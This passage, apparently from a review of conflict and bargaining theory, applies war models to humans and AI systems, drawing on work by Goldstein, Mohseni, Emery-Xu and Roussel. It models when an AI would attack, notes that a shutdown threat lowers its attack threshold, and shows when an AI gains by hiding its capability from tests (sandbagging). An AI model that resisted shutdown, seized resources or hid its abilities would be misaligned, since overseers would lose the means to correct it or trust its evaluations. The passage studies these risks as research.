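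The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems that have roughly human-level abilities and goals that conflict with people's. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect to get 40% of them by fighting. Any deal that gives the AI system between 40% and 60% is then better for both sides than war.

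A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win, which in this example means that their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. In a steeper contest, smaller errors about relative strength can cause that much disagreement. If the sides are equal, each would have to overestimate its relative strength by 67% at m = 1, but by only 19% at m = 3 and 5% at m = 10. The risk is greatest when the sides are close to equal. At m = 10, two sides that both know one of them is about twice as strong will agree on the winner even if their estimates of the ratio differ somewhat.

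Goldstein thinks that errors of this kind are especially likely between people and AI systems. People can't work out an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. No such war has happened before, and it might be fought over data and computer networks, where biological weapons would be useless against the AI systems. AI systems would make decisions faster than people can, and even their developers can't read their plans from the trained network.

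Goldstein accepts that the two sides might not disagree about a contest that is hard to judge, since both might be equally unsure. But he expects people and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and both have reasons to bluff. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always obey, and so to rate their own chance of winning at 100%. In the example above, those people would refuse any deal that gave them less than 80%, and no deal would be possible once the AI system rated its own chance above 25%.

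### Promises when power is shifting

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may be unable to keep a deal while the odds are changing. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a side that is weak now but will be strong later. To avoid a war now, it has to promise its opponent a generous share of future resources. If the shift in power is large and quick enough, it will want to break that promise once it is strong. The opponent can foresee this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

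Suppose that people and an AI system divide 100 units a year for two years. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps everything in both years. The system's chance of winning is 10% now and will be 90% next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 200, or 144 units. If they wait, they can get at most 100 units this year and 28 next year, because the system will then accept no less than the 72 it could expect from a war. That total of 128 is less than 144, so people do better to fight now.

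Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 150 units and the system 50, since the system can expect only 16 from a war now. The deal fails because the system can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is stronger.

In this example, people fight if the system's chance of winning will be above 70% next year. If its strength doubles every four months, a system that starts at 10% reaches 47% after a year at m = 1 and 98% at m = 3. The same growth therefore leaves room for a deal at m = 1 but not at m = 3. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capability for this reason.

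Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. He regards the sudden gains as among the most dangerous because, as Fearon argued in 1996, rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. In a steep contest, though, power could shift within weeks even if capability grew smoothly, and governments rarely renegotiate that quickly.

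*Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models power shifting over any number of periods, concludes that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist.

Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. An AI system would become weaker if people persuaded it to accept an off-switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over high ground, where whichever country gets it can then demand more.

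Defenders have less time to act early in a steep contest. If their chance of winning has slipped to 90% when they notice the problem, it falls to 67% after about nine months at m = 1, but after less than four weeks at m = 10. They could act without going to war by switching the system off or restricting its access to computers, as long as they still can.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising side doesn't start wars because it gains by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. The threshold formula suggests one way this could happen with an AI system. If the system with W at 100 and S and L at 50 learns that it has an even chance of being shut down while it waits, staying put is worth nothing to it on average, and its threshold falls from 67% to 33%. If people threaten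 to act early, they can therefore cause the system to attack sooner.

### Losing leverage without a war

Peace doesn't guarantee that people do well. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI depends on their leverage. That leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what people supply, such as labour and chips, and from the losses people could inflict on it if bargaining failed.

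In the model, people and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, it will agree to leave them better off than before only if:

share of its output lost without people + share of its output lost in a conflict > share of resources that people need

The last term is the share that would make people as well off as they were before AI. It shrinks as AI makes resources more productive. With the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people need 20% of the resources if AI makes those resources five times as productive in human hands. Suppose the AI would lose 30% of its output without people's cooperation and another 5% in a conflict. The total, 35%, is more than 20%, so a good deal for people is possible. If the AI would lose only 10% and 5%, the total would be less than 20% and no such deal would exist.

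Meeting the condition isn't enough, since an AI with strong bargaining power may pay people only enough to keep them working. Once people lose their leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI always has a use for more resources, the care required approaches perfect alignment with human interests as its capability grows.

Mohseni assumes the loss of leverage rather than deriving it. The assumptions are that a more capable AI depends less on people, loses a smaller share of its output in a conflict, bargains more strongly and can do more damage to people. The first assumption could fail if new tasks for people kept appearing. Mohseni also accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have, though an AI with unlimited goals would want their land and energy too.

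The model contains no contest success function, so it doesn't predict how quickly people would lose their leverage. Any leverage that came from their chance of winning a fight would fall as fast as that chance did. Leverage that came from their work would decline separately, as fast as machines replaced them.

Mohseni also studies the decision to halt AI development. People halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, and both sides can then lose a future they would have preferred. A binding promise would prevent that, but people can get one most easily while they still have leverage.

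Halting at the right time requires people to know how capable the AI is, but the AI may have an incentive to hide this. If people would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its ability, provided that highly capable systems are fairly rare and that it loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain. For example, if it values continuing at 100 and tests catch 40% of deceptions, it benefits from hiding whenever doing so loses it less than 60. This is true whatever its goals, so a system that hides its capability isn't necessarily hostile. Defenders who rely on capability tests to see parity approaching could therefore miss it, even if no system has ever attacked them.

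### Races between developers

AI developers also compete with one another, and a steep race gives each of them more reason to neglect safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and gains one unit of performance for each unit of safety it gives up. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster that would harm both states.

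The difference form converts the states' performance into their chances of winning the race, with a decisiveness parameter that corresponds to k. If a state is level with its rival and lowers its own safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% if k is 1, to 65% if k is 6, and to nearly 100% if k is 60. The temptation to cut corners therefore grows with steepness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states don't know each other's capability. When states do know it, the paper proves only that an extremely steep race is riskier than an extremely shallow one.

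Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks, while two states that learn they are close may both abandon safety to get ahead. In one example, the second effect outweighs the first only when k is above 6. In an infinitely steep race where losing is almost as bad as a disaster (0.9 on a scale where 1 is equally bad), a leader with a lead of 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5. With a lead of 0.09, it chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins.

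Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent far more on speed, and it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But nobody measured how decisive that race was, and Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident the participants sounded. The war also gave the participants other reasons to hurry.

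A close race isn't always the most dangerous, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the same kind of race and finds that when rivals are moderately hostile, the state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for a choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The parameter σ measures uncertainty, and 1/σ corresponds to k, so a low σ means a steep race.

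Their formulas cover a race between two equal states in which the winner takes everything. If σ is 0.2, each state prefers to pause, provided the other does, once the harm from losing control of the technology exceeds 0.8 times the value of winning safely. In a steeper race, where σ is 0.1, the harm must exceed 1.6 times that value. For a state to pause while the other races, the harm must exceed 2.2 times the value at σ = 0.2 and 8.9 times at σ = 0.1. Between the lower and higher thresholds, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, and that range is much wider in the steeper race.

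Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one wins. The model leaves out the possibility that nobody succeeds, which would lower the gain from racing.

### Noisy and decisive conflict in the laboratory

Experimenters can set how steep a contest is. In *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017) designed two games in which players with unequal resources meet repeatedly. In the Noisy Conflict game, spending more only raises a player's chance of winning, while in the Decisive Conflict game the player who spends more always wins. They compare how much players spend on fighting in each game, how unequal the players end up, and whether they settle into lasting peace.

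Hirshleifer's theory predicts more fighting and more inequality in the decisive game, as in the earlier example with 80 and 40 units of resources. The two games differ in steepness but not in how fast one player grows. Comparing them can help show whether steepness alone makes peace harder, but it doesn't address the problem of promises that a rising side can't keep.

*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, an earlier paper by the same team (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues), reports an experiment in which defeated players could destroy resources. When players met only once, this could reduce the effort they put into taking from each other. The threshold formula offers a possible reason. If defenders could destroy a quarter of what an AI system stood to win, W would fall from 100 to 75, and the chance of winning the system needs before it attacks would rise from 67% to 80%. That would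 delay the attack by four months at m = 1 and by 12 days at m = 10.
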